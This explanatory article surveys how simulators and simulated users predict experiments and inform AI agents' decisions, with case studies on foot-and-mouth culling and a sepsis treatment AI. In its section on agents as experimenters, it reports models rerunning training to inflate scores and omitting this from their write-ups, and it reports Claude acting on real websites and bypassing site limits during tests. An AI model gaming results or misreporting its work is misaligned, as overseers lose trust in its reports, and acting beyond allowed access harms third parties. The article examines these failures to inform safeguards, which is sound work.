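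The three Spotify researchers tried calibration on 417 headline tests from the website Upworthy, each comparing a headline that was a question with one that was not. Question headlines lowered the real click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini predicted a fall of 0.045 points, 39 per cent of the true effect, so shrinking that prediction would have made it less accurate. The researchers then fitted calibration models to real click rates for both kinds of headline. The best model predicted a fall of 0.079 points, which is statistically compatible with the real figure but only about two thirds of it.

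### Better results on easier tests

Other teams report higher accuracy, partly because they chose clearer cases. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026), Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, a second Amazon team, started with more than 90 past tests. They excluded those with an ambiguous real result, which left 20 on clicks and 20 on subscriptions. They built simulated customers from shopping histories and had them judge screenshots. The table shows how often, in per cent, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the result.

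| How the model answered | Clicks | Subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| One version at a time, yes or no | 40 | 40 |
| One version at a time, score from 1 to 10 | 40 | 45 |
| Both versions together, yes or no | 45 | 80 |
| Both versions together, score from 1 to 10 | 75 | 80 |

Seeing both versions lets the model compare them. But each figure has a standard error of roughly 10 percentage points, and the team picked the best format on the same tests it used to report accuracy, so that format's accuracy may be overstated. The results also depended on the model. With the last format, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in 78 per cent of all 40 tests, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 in 60 per cent.

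A company considering a new banner can't know in advance whether its live test will give a clear result, so it can't exclude the ambiguous cases. Benomar and colleagues found that predictions were least reliable when the real effect was near zero, as it is for many small changes.

In a later paper on Shopify's system, also called *SimGym*, Li, Malik and colleagues (2026) report that the system correctly predicted the direction of 77 per cent of changes in how often shoppers added something to their basket. They chose shops with plenty of traffic and substantial visual differences between the two designs. The result is encouraging for similar redesigns, but it is little evidence of how well the system would predict the effect of rewording a sentence.

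*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) is a useful check on such figures because it fixed its predictions and analysis plans before the results came in. In its first trial, on 67 cases, the model's apparent accuracy came from exploiting how common each outcome was. A larger trial, on 330 cases, found weak but real skill, with a kappa of 0.141 (95 per cent interval 0.034 to 0.248). Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance a forecaster achieves. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, this kappa corresponds to an accuracy of 57 per cent. Human experts did no better than chance in a small comparison, so even a weak simulator might improve on how a company now chooses what to test.

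### Simulated users who are too easy to serve

Developers also use simulated customers to test AI agents that deal with the public. A common test is τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline bookings or shop orders for a customer played by a language model. The customer follows written instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and software checks whether the agent changed a database correctly.

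In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer and compared them with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8 per cent with the easiest.

Simulated customers made the agent's work easier. They tended to give all the details at once, whereas a real customer might mention only a return and a first name. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 per cent of its messages were polite and 1 per cent were short, compared with 15 per cent and 29 per cent for people. Simulated customers were also less likely to accuse the agent of being unhelpful.

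This could mislead developers who use the simulation to choose between agents, because it may not raise every agent's score equally. An agent that is good at getting missing details out of an impatient customer gains little from that skill when the customer volunteers everything, so the simulation could favour an agent that would do worse with the public.

Making the simulator more human is not easy. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. More capable models were not consistently more realistic either.

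Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. GPT-4o's success rate as the agent on 115 shop tasks was 67.0 per cent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed both the agent and the simulator could mistake this 9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

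People recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then took part in 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of simulated success from 0 to 100 per cent. The average success rate was therefore 50 per cent in simulation, compared with 45.2 per cent for the American participants. These averages are close only because larger errors cancelled out. Real customers succeeded 31 per cent of the time on tasks where simulated customers never did, and 39 per cent of the time where simulated customers succeeded 60 per cent of the time. The average gap across the levels was 15.1 points.

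The gap also varied between groups of speakers. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Average gap from simulation (points) | Success with the agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7 |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2 |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0 |

The differences in success rates between countries could be due to chance, but the difference between the two American dialects was statistically significant and grew with age. Among participants over 55, the success rate was 52.1 per cent for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A benefits office that tested its telephone assistant only on simulated claimants would have no warning that the assistant serves one of these groups much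 worse.

### Simulation before and during a live test

None of these results justifies launching a change on simulated evidence alone. Simulation is better supported as a way to decide what to study next, because a wrong suggestion at that stage does little harm. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) describes twelve industry cases in which simulated users, including stand-ins for people who are hard to recruit, helped teams form hypotheses for further study.

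Screening out likely losers requires a better simulator, but even a moderately accurate one can be useful. Suppose the benefits office has 100 draft letters, 50 that would raise renewals and 50 that would lower them, and it can test only 50 on real claimants. If it picks 50 at random, it will test about 25 good letters. A simulator that judges 70 per cent of each kind correctly would pass 35 good letters and 15 bad ones. At 57 per cent accuracy, it would pass 28 or 29 good ones, hardly better than choosing at random.

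Even at 70 per cent, the office needs the live test to catch the 15 harmful letters that pass, and it loses 15 good ones that never get a live test. Hut and Masoero warn that those losses may affect particular customers, since a simulator is likely to reject changes that help people it represents badly. The office could limit this risk by live-testing a few rejected letters, which would also show how often the simulator is wrong. For now, the case for screening is strongest for large, visible changes and weak for small ones.

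Simulation can also make a live test more precise. Suppose that, by chance, the claimants who get the new letter include more people who would have renewed anyway. If a model predicted each claimant's chance of renewing beforehand, the office can correct for this imbalance with a regression of the real outcomes on the letter and the prediction. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, recommend this method. If r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes within each group:

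variance with the prediction = (1 − r²) × variance without it

If the predictions are useless, r is zero and the regression gives them almost no weight, so the office loses almost nothing by including them in a reasonably large trial. An r of 0.37 lowers the variance by 14 per cent, about the same reduction as adding 16 per cent more participants.

This approach is safe only if it estimates the effect itself from real outcomes. Arbour and colleagues also tried using the model to predict the outcome each participant would have had in the other condition. In an experiment on how to present a choice of green energy, the real effect was a rise of 24.7 percentage points, but the data with these predictions filled in showed a fall of 19.6 points.

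Even the safe method brought modest gains. The table shows how much each kind of information reduced the variance, in per cent.

| Experiment | Language model's prediction | Other data about the person | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ donation survey | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Green energy survey | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| Marketing email | 1.1 | 2.9 | none given |
| Search ranking on an online platform | 1.3 | 15.5 | 16.4 |

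In the last experiment, the other data was how often each user had completed the same action before the test. The benefits office has a similar record of who renewed on time last year. Adding that record to the analysis might well help more than simulating the claimants.

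## Do AI agents use a simulator well when they have one?

An agent can make a bad decision with a good simulator. Suppose the benefits office has an accurate model of its telephone queue. The agent might never run it, or might simulate sending 200 letters when the plan is to send 10,000. It might accept an average wait of four minutes and overlook the Monday when nobody gets through. It might see the queue jam in the simulation and send the letters anyway. If the rollout then fails, researchers can't tell from the failure alone whether the simulator or the agent caused it. They can separate the two causes by giving agents a simulator that makes no errors.

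### Nine models with a perfect simulator

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on nine models that can interpret images. (A "world model" is a simulator that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change.) The models had to cross a grid without falling, find their way to a target, move objects with a robot arm, and solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The simulator was an exact copy of the task. An agent could try a move in the copy and see the result before making that move for real or choosing another.

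Each model worked under three conditions. In the first it wasn't told about the simulator, in the second it could use the simulator at any time, and in the third it had to simulate each action before taking it. The table compares the first two conditions for six of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Cases in which it used the simulator | Success without the simulator | Success with the option to use it |
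|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21 | 47 | 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 40 | 36 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6 | 35 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22 | 37 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 | 20 | 20 |

Six of the nine models did worse when they could use a simulator, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Only the two GPT-5 models improved. The published usage rates imply 684 cases per model, so chance alone would typically shift each difference by up to about 2.7 points. The GPT-5 gains could therefore be due to chance, but Llama-4-Maverick's 8-point loss almost certainly isn't.

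Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused about 15 per cent of the predictions. Some agents made a new plan after every simulation and never carried any of them out. Others used the simulator to confirm a single guess when they could have compared several. Agents also succeeded less often in cases where they called the simulator more, but this may be because they called it more in hard cases.

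Making simulation compulsory lowered success further. Part of this loss may come from the test's step limit. In the published algorithm, simulated moves count towards the limit just as real ones do, so an agent that simulates every move first can make only half as many real moves.

The same models also answered questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. Several used it in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, and GPT-5 never did. That may have been sensible, because the generated images sometimes contained faults and accuracy was almost the same with and without them. Ignoring the simulator is harder to justify on the interactive tasks, where it was always right.

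The study tested nine models, none of them Claude or Gemini, and the newest was GPT-5, from August 2025. So its results are weak evidence about how often a model from late 2026 would use a simulator.

### When the simulator is a language model

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, did the reverse of Qian's experiment, keeping the agent's decision rule fixed and changing the simulator. They used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and then carry them out at the same time. A rules engine can calculate the true result of any set of orders.

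At each turn the agent drew up as many as ten candidate sets of orders, used the simulator to predict the board after each, and chose the best. The simulator was a small language model trained on 320,000 recorded moves. When the simulator also received the other players' orders, the agent gained nearly as much from choosing among ten candidates as it did with the real engine. Without those orders, which no player has in advance, the agent gained almost nothing. Its predicted gain still rose as it considered more candidates, which is another example of the winner's curse.

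Newer models had similar trouble. Plans the agent made using GPT-6-Sol as the simulator succeeded far less often in the real engine than plans it made using the engine itself.

The simulators also predicted effects that didn't exist. Ni and colleagues changed the agent's orders and selected the cases where this didn't affect the next board. Two models trained on Diplomacy predicted a difference in 52 and 60 per cent of these cases. Their predictions mixed the effect of the agent's orders with the effect of the moves they had generated for the other players. Giving them the other players' recorded orders reduced the rates of false differences to 33 and 29 per cent. Giving those orders to GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol, which had no Diplomacy training, raised their rates from 46 and 40 per cent to 90 and 83 per cent.

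An agent comparing two letters could likewise ask the simulator to predict the outcome of each with everything else held the same. Holding everything else the same is valid in Diplomacy because nobody can react to an order until the next round. Claimants do react to letters, so holding their behaviour fixed would remove the effect the agent wants to measure. The agent should fix only what the letter can't influence, such as who moves house that month.

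A capable agent can be a poor simulator, so the agent's own model may not be a good choice to play the claimants. In *OccuBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 came first among eight agents on professional tasks, completing 79.6 per cent of them when Gemini 3 Flash simulated the workplace. When GPT-5.2 simulated the workplace, the eight agents completed only 29.3 per cent on average, compared with 67.9 per cent under Gemini. Agents sometimes failed even though they had used the same tools in the same order under both simulators.

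### Teaching agents when to look ahead

Telling an agent when to use a tool has limited effect. The models in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) called tools even when they could answer directly, the opposite of GPT-5's fault in Qian's picture questions. Prompts that discouraged unnecessary calls, or told the model to consider first whether it needed the tool, gave little control. Yet a simple classifier could predict from the model's internal activity whether a call was necessary, so the model had information that its behaviour didn't reflect.

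Training can change that behaviour. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide at each step whether to make a new plan, continue the old one or simply act. A plan lists the next actions and the situation the model expects after each. The models learned first from examples and then by reinforcement learning, which lengthened the average plan by 22.8 per cent but raised the frequency of planning by only 2 percentage points. On mathematics, science, data analysis and web research, the larger model was about as accurate as models more than 20 times its size.

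In that study the model was its own simulator, and its reward depended on the final answer and the format of the output, not on whether the situations it predicted came about. This matters little for a mathematics problem, where a correct answer is useful however the model found it. A benefits agent would have no known correct answers to be scored against, and if its reward were the simulated renewal rate, it would learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

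Testing actions in a simulator has also helped agents that operate software. In *MCP-Cosmos*, Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026) had agents try a sequence of tool calls in a simulator and revise it before running it for real. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of the field, these agents made more successful calls and entered more accurate values across more than 20 tasks. The survey still lists when to simulate and how to use the result among the central open problems.

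### Agents that build the simulator

An office without a model of its telephone queue could ask the agent to write one. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) tested this with factories in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*. A frontier agent built models from written descriptions, ranging from a single machine to a whole production line. It succeeded in 93 of 108 attempts, each taking about two minutes.

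The other 15 models all ran and gave plausible but wrong answers. Only comparison with independent reference models exposed them all. An office that asked for one model and checked only that it ran would have about a one in seven chance of using a wrong one. Comparing two models would help. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time, but the same agent may build the same misunderstanding into both.

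Comparing results can also reveal human mistakes. The agent rebuilt a robotic welding workshop from a published study in two software systems, and its results disagreed with those of the expert's model, which contained an error. Once the researchers corrected it, the results agreed to within 1 per cent.

### Agents in charge of a simulated country

Several studies have a language model set policy inside a simulator, which tests how it governs but not always how it uses a simulator. *Exploring the opportunities and challenges of using large language models* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4 to keep meat production at its initial level in a model of European land use. Demand for meat rose for 70 years, and the agent could raise or lower a tax by up to five steps at a time. Without a tax, production ended about 140 per cent away from the target. The basic agent reduced this gap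 to between 100 and 120 per cent, and closed it once demand stopped rising.

A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines its best candidates, kept production close to the target almost throughout. It had a large advantage over GPT-4 because it could score whole sequences of taxes by their results over the entire simulation, while GPT-4 was given only the past gaps and its own past decisions. The comparison therefore shows the value of testing policies in simulation first more than any weakness in GPT-4's judgment. The algorithm's taxes also jumped up and down from year to year, and they were tuned to a single simulated future, so they might do badly in any other.

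GPT-4's explanations show what an agent can get wrong when it can't simulate the alternative. When production first rose above the target, the agent blamed its earlier tax cut, although the main cause was growing demand, which it couldn't see. Later it concluded that its tax increases had made the surplus worse, and then raised the tax again. Running the model with and without the tax would have shown the tax's effect in both cases.

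The agent chose erratically and never reached the target when it had to state its decision before its reasons. An agent that learned from its earlier decisions did best, moving the tax in small steps. A committee of five roles, including an economist and an environmentalist, did worse than the basic agent, mainly because it avoided large changes that would provoke opposition.

In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (2026), a language model acted as a city's mayor and set restrictions on businesses every week. The study used two simulated cities, one where only the mayor's policy affected the spread of the disease and one where residents also changed their behaviour. It tested four setups, each in 10 runs per city: a basic agent, an agent given a short explanation of how infections lead to more infections, an ensemble of agents, and an ensemble given the explanation.

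The basic mayor tightened the rules when cases rose and relaxed them when cases fell, so it always acted late, because infections take time to appear in the figures. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* reports that the explanation alone cut total cases by about a third, and that the ensemble with the explanation halved them in the first city. A few sentences of theory thus provided some of the benefit that the mayor could have gained by looking ahead in a simulator. But fewer cases don't prove that the policy was better, since a mayor who closed every business would also reduce them.

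*Economic World Model* (2026) comes closer to the benefits agent's situation. A language model proposed tax or pension policies, simulated each one and picked the best. In a scenario with an epidemic, this raised the total reward, which measured economic output, by 6.6 per cent for taxes and 1.7 per cent for pensions compared with the same approach without the simulations. Agents in *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) reduced infections by 25.7 per cent and deaths by 34.0 per cent compared with the policies that five American states had followed. All of these gains are simulated, so they are evidence only that agents can find policies that score well in a simulator.

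The agent also needs to know what the score leaves out. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), models ran a simulated company, and three newer ones ended their best runs with more cash than they started with. Claude Fable 5 kept a small group of customers into the final week, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol had none left by the end. Because the simulation stops on a fixed day, the score doesn't include what customers would have paid later. An agent that reported only the cash could therefore recommend a strategy that leaves the company with no future income.

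### The agent as experimenter

An agent that designs, runs and reports its own tests can mislead the people who rely on it in many ways. For example, it can stop a test as soon as the result looks favourable. Suppose a new letter works no differently from the current one, and the agent compares them on ten equal batches of simulated claimants, checking after each batch whether the difference so far is significant at the 5 per cent level. If it stops at the first significant difference, it will report a false effect in about 19 per cent of such tests, rather than the 5 per cent expected from a single check at the end.

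An agent could also repeat the test and report only the best run. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that two models did this. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a training method for language models. They were meant to match a recent human-invented method that neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after adjustment for training time, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

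Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. Their transcripts show they recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, while Sol left them out of its own. Both models also described the new mechanisms at length, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

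This was a single task in machine-learning research, not social policy, so it can't show how often agents behave this way. But an agent could do the same at least as easily in a policy simulator, where another run may take seconds. The error would also take longer to find. Owen and Bye could inspect the code and the transcripts, whereas a benefits office that trusted the write-up might discover the error only after months of real renewals.

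Readers can't correct for repeated runs unless they know how many there were. The office should therefore set the number of runs and the main outcome before the first run, and have the simulator's software record every run in a log that the agent can't edit. Someone other than the agent should compare the log with the report. A second AI may not be enough for this. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that an automated reviewer of agents' papers couldn't be trusted by itself, and that reviewers who also examined the underlying files uncovered three kinds of failure.

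### Keeping the test away from the real system

In Qian's set-up, every action carries a label that sends it either to a copy of the task or to the real one. If the benefits agent worked this way, with one wrong label it would post 10,000 real letters. The risk is greater if the agent tests thoroughly, because it will deliberately try letters that might frighten people or jam the telephone line. Posting test letters by mistake would also mean that the office's records no longer showed what happens under the present policy.

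Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

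Telling an agent that it is in a simulation does not prevent real effects, because the people who tell it may be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The system itself has to keep the agent's actions from having real effects. The office can give the agent a copy of the database and a mail service that delivers nothing, and withhold any password or network connection that reaches the live service.

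## How does a wrong simulator lead to a confident, harmful intervention?

An agent can run every test properly, report every run and still cause harm if its simulator leaves out something important. The error passes through several stages before it causes harm, and each stage looks reasonable to someone who sees only the simulator's output.

### From a missing reaction to a harmful letter

Suppose the benefits office invites claimants to an interview and half of them attend. The current letter contains no warning. The agent drafts four versions that warn, with increasing severity, that payments may stop if the claimant doesn't attend. The simulator includes people who attend because of the warning but leaves out people who conclude that the office has already decided against them and see no point in coming. The table shows the effects on attendance in percentage points.

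| Warning | Simulated effect | Claimants put off | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | +0.5 | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| Firm | +1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Strong | +1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Severe | +2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

The office once tried the mild warning, so its records can test the simulator only on that warning, where the error is a tenth of a point. The agent picks the severe warning because it has the highest simulated score, but it also has the largest error. The search for the best treatment dose similarly ended on the one dose where the model failed. The agent then simulates a million claimants per letter to check its choice, but a larger simulation doesn't correct the simulator's error. Nothing in the records contradicts the result, because nobody has ever received the severe warning.

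After the rollout, attendance falls from 50 to 49 per cent, and the agent uses the simulator to find out why. In the simulator, the letter adds 2 percentage points, so the agent calculates that attendance would have been 47 per cent without it. The agent then blames the fall on something else, such as a bad month, and may propose an even harsher letter.

### More runs, less doubt, same error

The million simulated claimants did harm of their own, because they removed a doubt that was justified. When about half of the people attend, the 95 per cent interval for an estimated effect of 2 points, with n simulated people per letter, is:

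2 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.5 / n)

| Simulated people per letter | Interval for the effect (points) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.4 to +6.4 |
| 10,000 | +0.6 to +3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | +1.9 to +2.1 |

The true effect is −1, and only the interval from the smallest simulation contains it. An agent that stopped there would have reported that the letter might help or harm. If the estimate stays at 2 as the simulation grows, the interval excludes the true effect once there are about 2,100 people per letter, and excludes zero once there are about 4,800. Beyond that size, the agent can call a harmful letter a statistically significant improvement.

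The interval covers only sampling uncertainty, the chance error that comes from simulating a limited number of people. It leaves out parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers inside the simulator. If each increase in severity might bring in between 0.4 and 0.6 per cent of claimants instead of exactly 0.5, the severe letter's simulated effect would lie between 1.6 and 2.4 points. To measure this doubt, the agent has to vary the settings over a realistic range rather than repeat the simulation with the same ones.

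Even then, every answer is positive, because a warning in this simulator can only raise attendance. Uncertainty about whether a simulator contains the right mechanisms is called structural uncertainty, and running one simulator more times or with different settings cannot measure it. Building other simulators with different mechanisms reveals some of it, but only for mechanisms that somebody has thought of. In *Wrong, but Useful*, a study of infectious disease models, Christley, Mort and colleagues (2013) point out that only some uncertainties can be quantified and that modellers tend to discuss the ones that better measurement could reduce.

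### The foot-and-mouth cull of 2001

The dispute over Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic shows how hard it can be to establish afterwards whether a modelled policy helped, although no AI agent was involved. *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (National Audit Office, 2002) reports that the virus, which infects cattle, sheep and pigs, had already reached at least 57 farms when a laboratory confirmed it on 20 February. More than six million animals were then slaughtered, over four million of them to control the disease and the rest for welfare reasons, mostly because farmers could not move them.

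By mid-March the authorities were falling behind. The official Foot and Mouth Disease 2001 Inquiry found that in the first four weeks they culled only one infected farm in ten within 24 hours of the owner's report. The government's scientific advisers, who included several teams of modellers, warned that cases could grow exponentially. In late March the government adopted a policy of slaughtering animals on infected farms within 24 hours and on neighbouring farms within 48, even if the neighbours' animals looked healthy. The slaughter on neighbouring farms became known as the contiguous cull and eventually took in more than 3,600 farms.

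The chief scientific adviser, David King, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the epidemic had closely followed the forecast for this policy. Critics say the epidemic would have declined anyway. Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011) argue in *Destructive tension* that banning livestock movements and slaughtering animals on infected farms had controlled the spread seven days before the contiguous cull began. Christley and colleagues quote a review that puts the peak of new infections between 19 and 21 March, also before the cull.

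If these dates are right, the cull can't have caused the initial fall, and the accurate forecast is no evidence that it did. But the cull could still have made the decline faster.

*Use and abuse of mathematical models* (Kitching and colleagues, 2006) describes the culling policy as "driven by unvalidated predictive models". In *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks* (2016), Alex Donaldson, who sat with Kitching on the government's advisory group, writes that the Imperial College model behind the rule did not account for which species a farm kept, although species differ greatly in how much virus they give off and how much it takes to infect them. He says the model also assumed that a whole herd caught the virus at once and gave off the maximum amount until slaughter. Donaldson and Mansley are both committed opponents of the cull, but an error of this kind would make an infected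 farm look more dangerous to its neighbours than it was, and the cull more useful.

The modellers' own reassessment supported the cull. Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, simulated the epidemic with different versions of the cull. The actual epidemic lasted 220 days, and 10,598 farms lost animals.

| Simulated policy | Farms losing animals (95% range) | Days |
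|---|---|---|
| No contiguous cull | 13,145 (9,499–16,188) | 346 |
| Culling the neighbours at lowest risk | 11,405 (9,105–13,186) | 234 |
| Culling neighbours at random | 10,413 (8,504–11,796) | 208 |
| Culling all neighbours | 9,223 (7,525–11,040) | 195 |

Tildesley and colleagues place the real cull between the second and third rows, which implies that it saved roughly 1,700 to 2,700 farms. They also find that officials culled mostly small sheep farms, although farms with many cattle were at greater risk, and that this choice led to the loss of another 1,000 to 2,000 farms.

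The figure of 13,145 comes from an adapted version of a model that researchers built during the epidemic, with settings fitted to that epidemic. Nobody can observe 2001 without the cull, so the comparison has to come from a model. A critic who rejects the model's assumptions about how the virus spreads will also reject its estimate of the number of farms saved. The later model does address part of Donaldson's objection, because risk in it depends on the number of cattle and sheep on each farm.

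An earlier test of the same type of model, *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic* (Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues, 2008), compared simulated epidemics with one another and with the real one. A run identified 12 per cent of the farms that reported infection in the real epidemic, and 13.5 per cent of those that reported it in another run. Because the two figures are close, the low accuracy may reflect chance in which farms catch the virus more than faults in the model.

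The result was different for culled farms. Over short periods, two simulation runs could agree on more than 60 per cent of them, but a run matched reality on only about 20 to 25 per cent. The simulated cull followed fixed rules, whereas real officials judged farms case by case. An analyst who looked only at how well the runs agreed would have concluded that the culls were easy to predict.

Agreement between different models reassured the government too. Hansard (2002) records a minister saying that results from all the models used in the epidemic were "broadly consistent". A modeller interviewed by Christley and colleagues pointed out that the models "may all share the same inaccuracy". *A Bayesian Ensemble Approach for Epidemiological Projections* later combined forecasts made under differing assumptions, with and without the contiguous cull. This accounts for some uncertainty about model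 structure, but not for mechanisms missing from every model.

A model's uncertainties can also get lost when modellers report to policymakers. One modeller told Christley and colleagues how hard it is to persuade a policymaker to rely on a model while explaining that the model is wrong. One user of such models reported spending little time on uncertain parameters and trusting that scientists had done some checking. An agent creates the same problem when it gives its supervisor only a single narrow interval.

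More than ten years after the epidemic, specialists still disagree about whether cattle become infectious before they show signs of the disease, and the case for the cull depends on the answer. *Relationship between clinical signs and transmission of an infectious disease* (Charleston, Bankowski and colleagues, 2011) reported experiments in which cattle became infectious on average half a day after they showed signs, and stayed infectious for only 1.7 days. If farmers can spot the disease before it spreads, there is less reason to kill healthy-looking animals on neighbouring farms. One of the experimenters, Mark Woolhouse, had also co-written the reassessment in favour of the cull. Donaldson opposed the cull, but he rejects the experiments because they missed critical time points and because washing between them removed virus from the surroundings.

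### The AI Clinician and its missing patients

The AI Clinician is an example of doubtful evidence rather than documented harm to patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that learned a treatment policy from hospital records. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) explains that the system sorts patients into 750 states and, for each state, picks the treatment with the highest estimated value from 25 options. The value depends on survival after 90 days, and the system makes a new choice every four hours.

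The developers compared this policy with the doctors' using self-normalised weighting of the records that matched it. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found that this method can favour an absurd policy. They applied it to a policy of giving no drugs to anyone, which scored higher than the doctors' policy in most repetitions.

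Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill, and 5 per cent of them die with or without drugs. The other 400 are severely ill and always get drugs, and 40 per cent of them die. Overall mortality under the doctors' treatment is then (30 + 160) / 1,000, or 19 per cent. The only patients who went without drugs were mildly ill, so the estimated mortality of a no-drugs policy is 5 per cent, but withholding drugs from the severely ill patients could kill many of them.

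The developers replied within weeks in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agree that the no-drug estimate covers only the healthiest patients, and say it therefore can't be compared with the others. They argue that the same bias can't explain their own policy, because that policy gives more vasopressors than doctors do. They also object that Jeter and colleagues used a different model and a small fraction of the data.

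This reply rules out the simplest form of the bias. But patients whose treatment matched the AI's choices may still have been healthier in ways that the 750 states don't capture, and weighting would then overstate the policy's benefit. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag that used a sepsis simulator, so the policy's true performance could be measured. They hid each patient's glucose level and diabetes status from the learning algorithm. Both weighting and a model fitted to the records gave optimistic estimates of the resulting policy, which then did badly in the simulator.

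The developers also simulated 2.5 million courses of illness, in 1,000 batches of 2,500, and predicted a mortality of 22.47 per cent, reassuringly close to the real figure of 22.5 per cent. But the simulated patients received the treatments that doctors had chosen, so the match doesn't show how patients would do under the AI's policy. Predicted mortality varied between batches by 0.86 percentage points, close to the 0.84 that chance alone would produce in groups of 2,500, so the precision of the result reflects almost entirely sampling uncertainty.

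To keep the policy close to actual practice, the developers barred it from choosing treatments that doctors had hardly ever used. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of patients had received the treatment it chose. In the other 237, nearly a third, 5 per cent or fewer had. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports a criticism of such systems that applies here: among the sickest patients, common treatments have reliably poor outcomes, while a rare one can look excellent because a few patients who got it survived. An optimiser will then choose the rare treatment for the sickest patients.

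Some of the criticism of these methods came from the AI Clinician's own developers, three of whom co-wrote *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* credits Gottesman with the warning that such systems can be affected by hidden confounding. In 2019, the developers wrote that their system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients and first needed testing on new cases.

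Later sepsis policies have the same problem. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* notes that they also rely on off-policy evaluation, so reliable measures of their performance "remain elusive". *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examines how AI advice changes critical care doctors' choices and has experts rate the quality of the treatments. Expert ratings are useful additional evidence because they don't depend on which patients happened to get which drug, but they don't show who would have survived.

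### Has an AI agent done this yet?

As of early December 2026, there is no known documented case of an AI agent testing a change in its own simulation, making the change for real because of the result, and harming people. The incidents in which Claude acted on real websites had other causes, such as an internet connection that Claude had been told in its instructions it did not have.

The absence of cases is only mildly reassuring, because few agents have had both a simulator and the authority to act on it, and the companies and governments that use simulated people mostly leave the decision to a person. A case would also be hard to recognise. In the interview example, the office sees a one-point fall and already has an explanation for it from the simulator.

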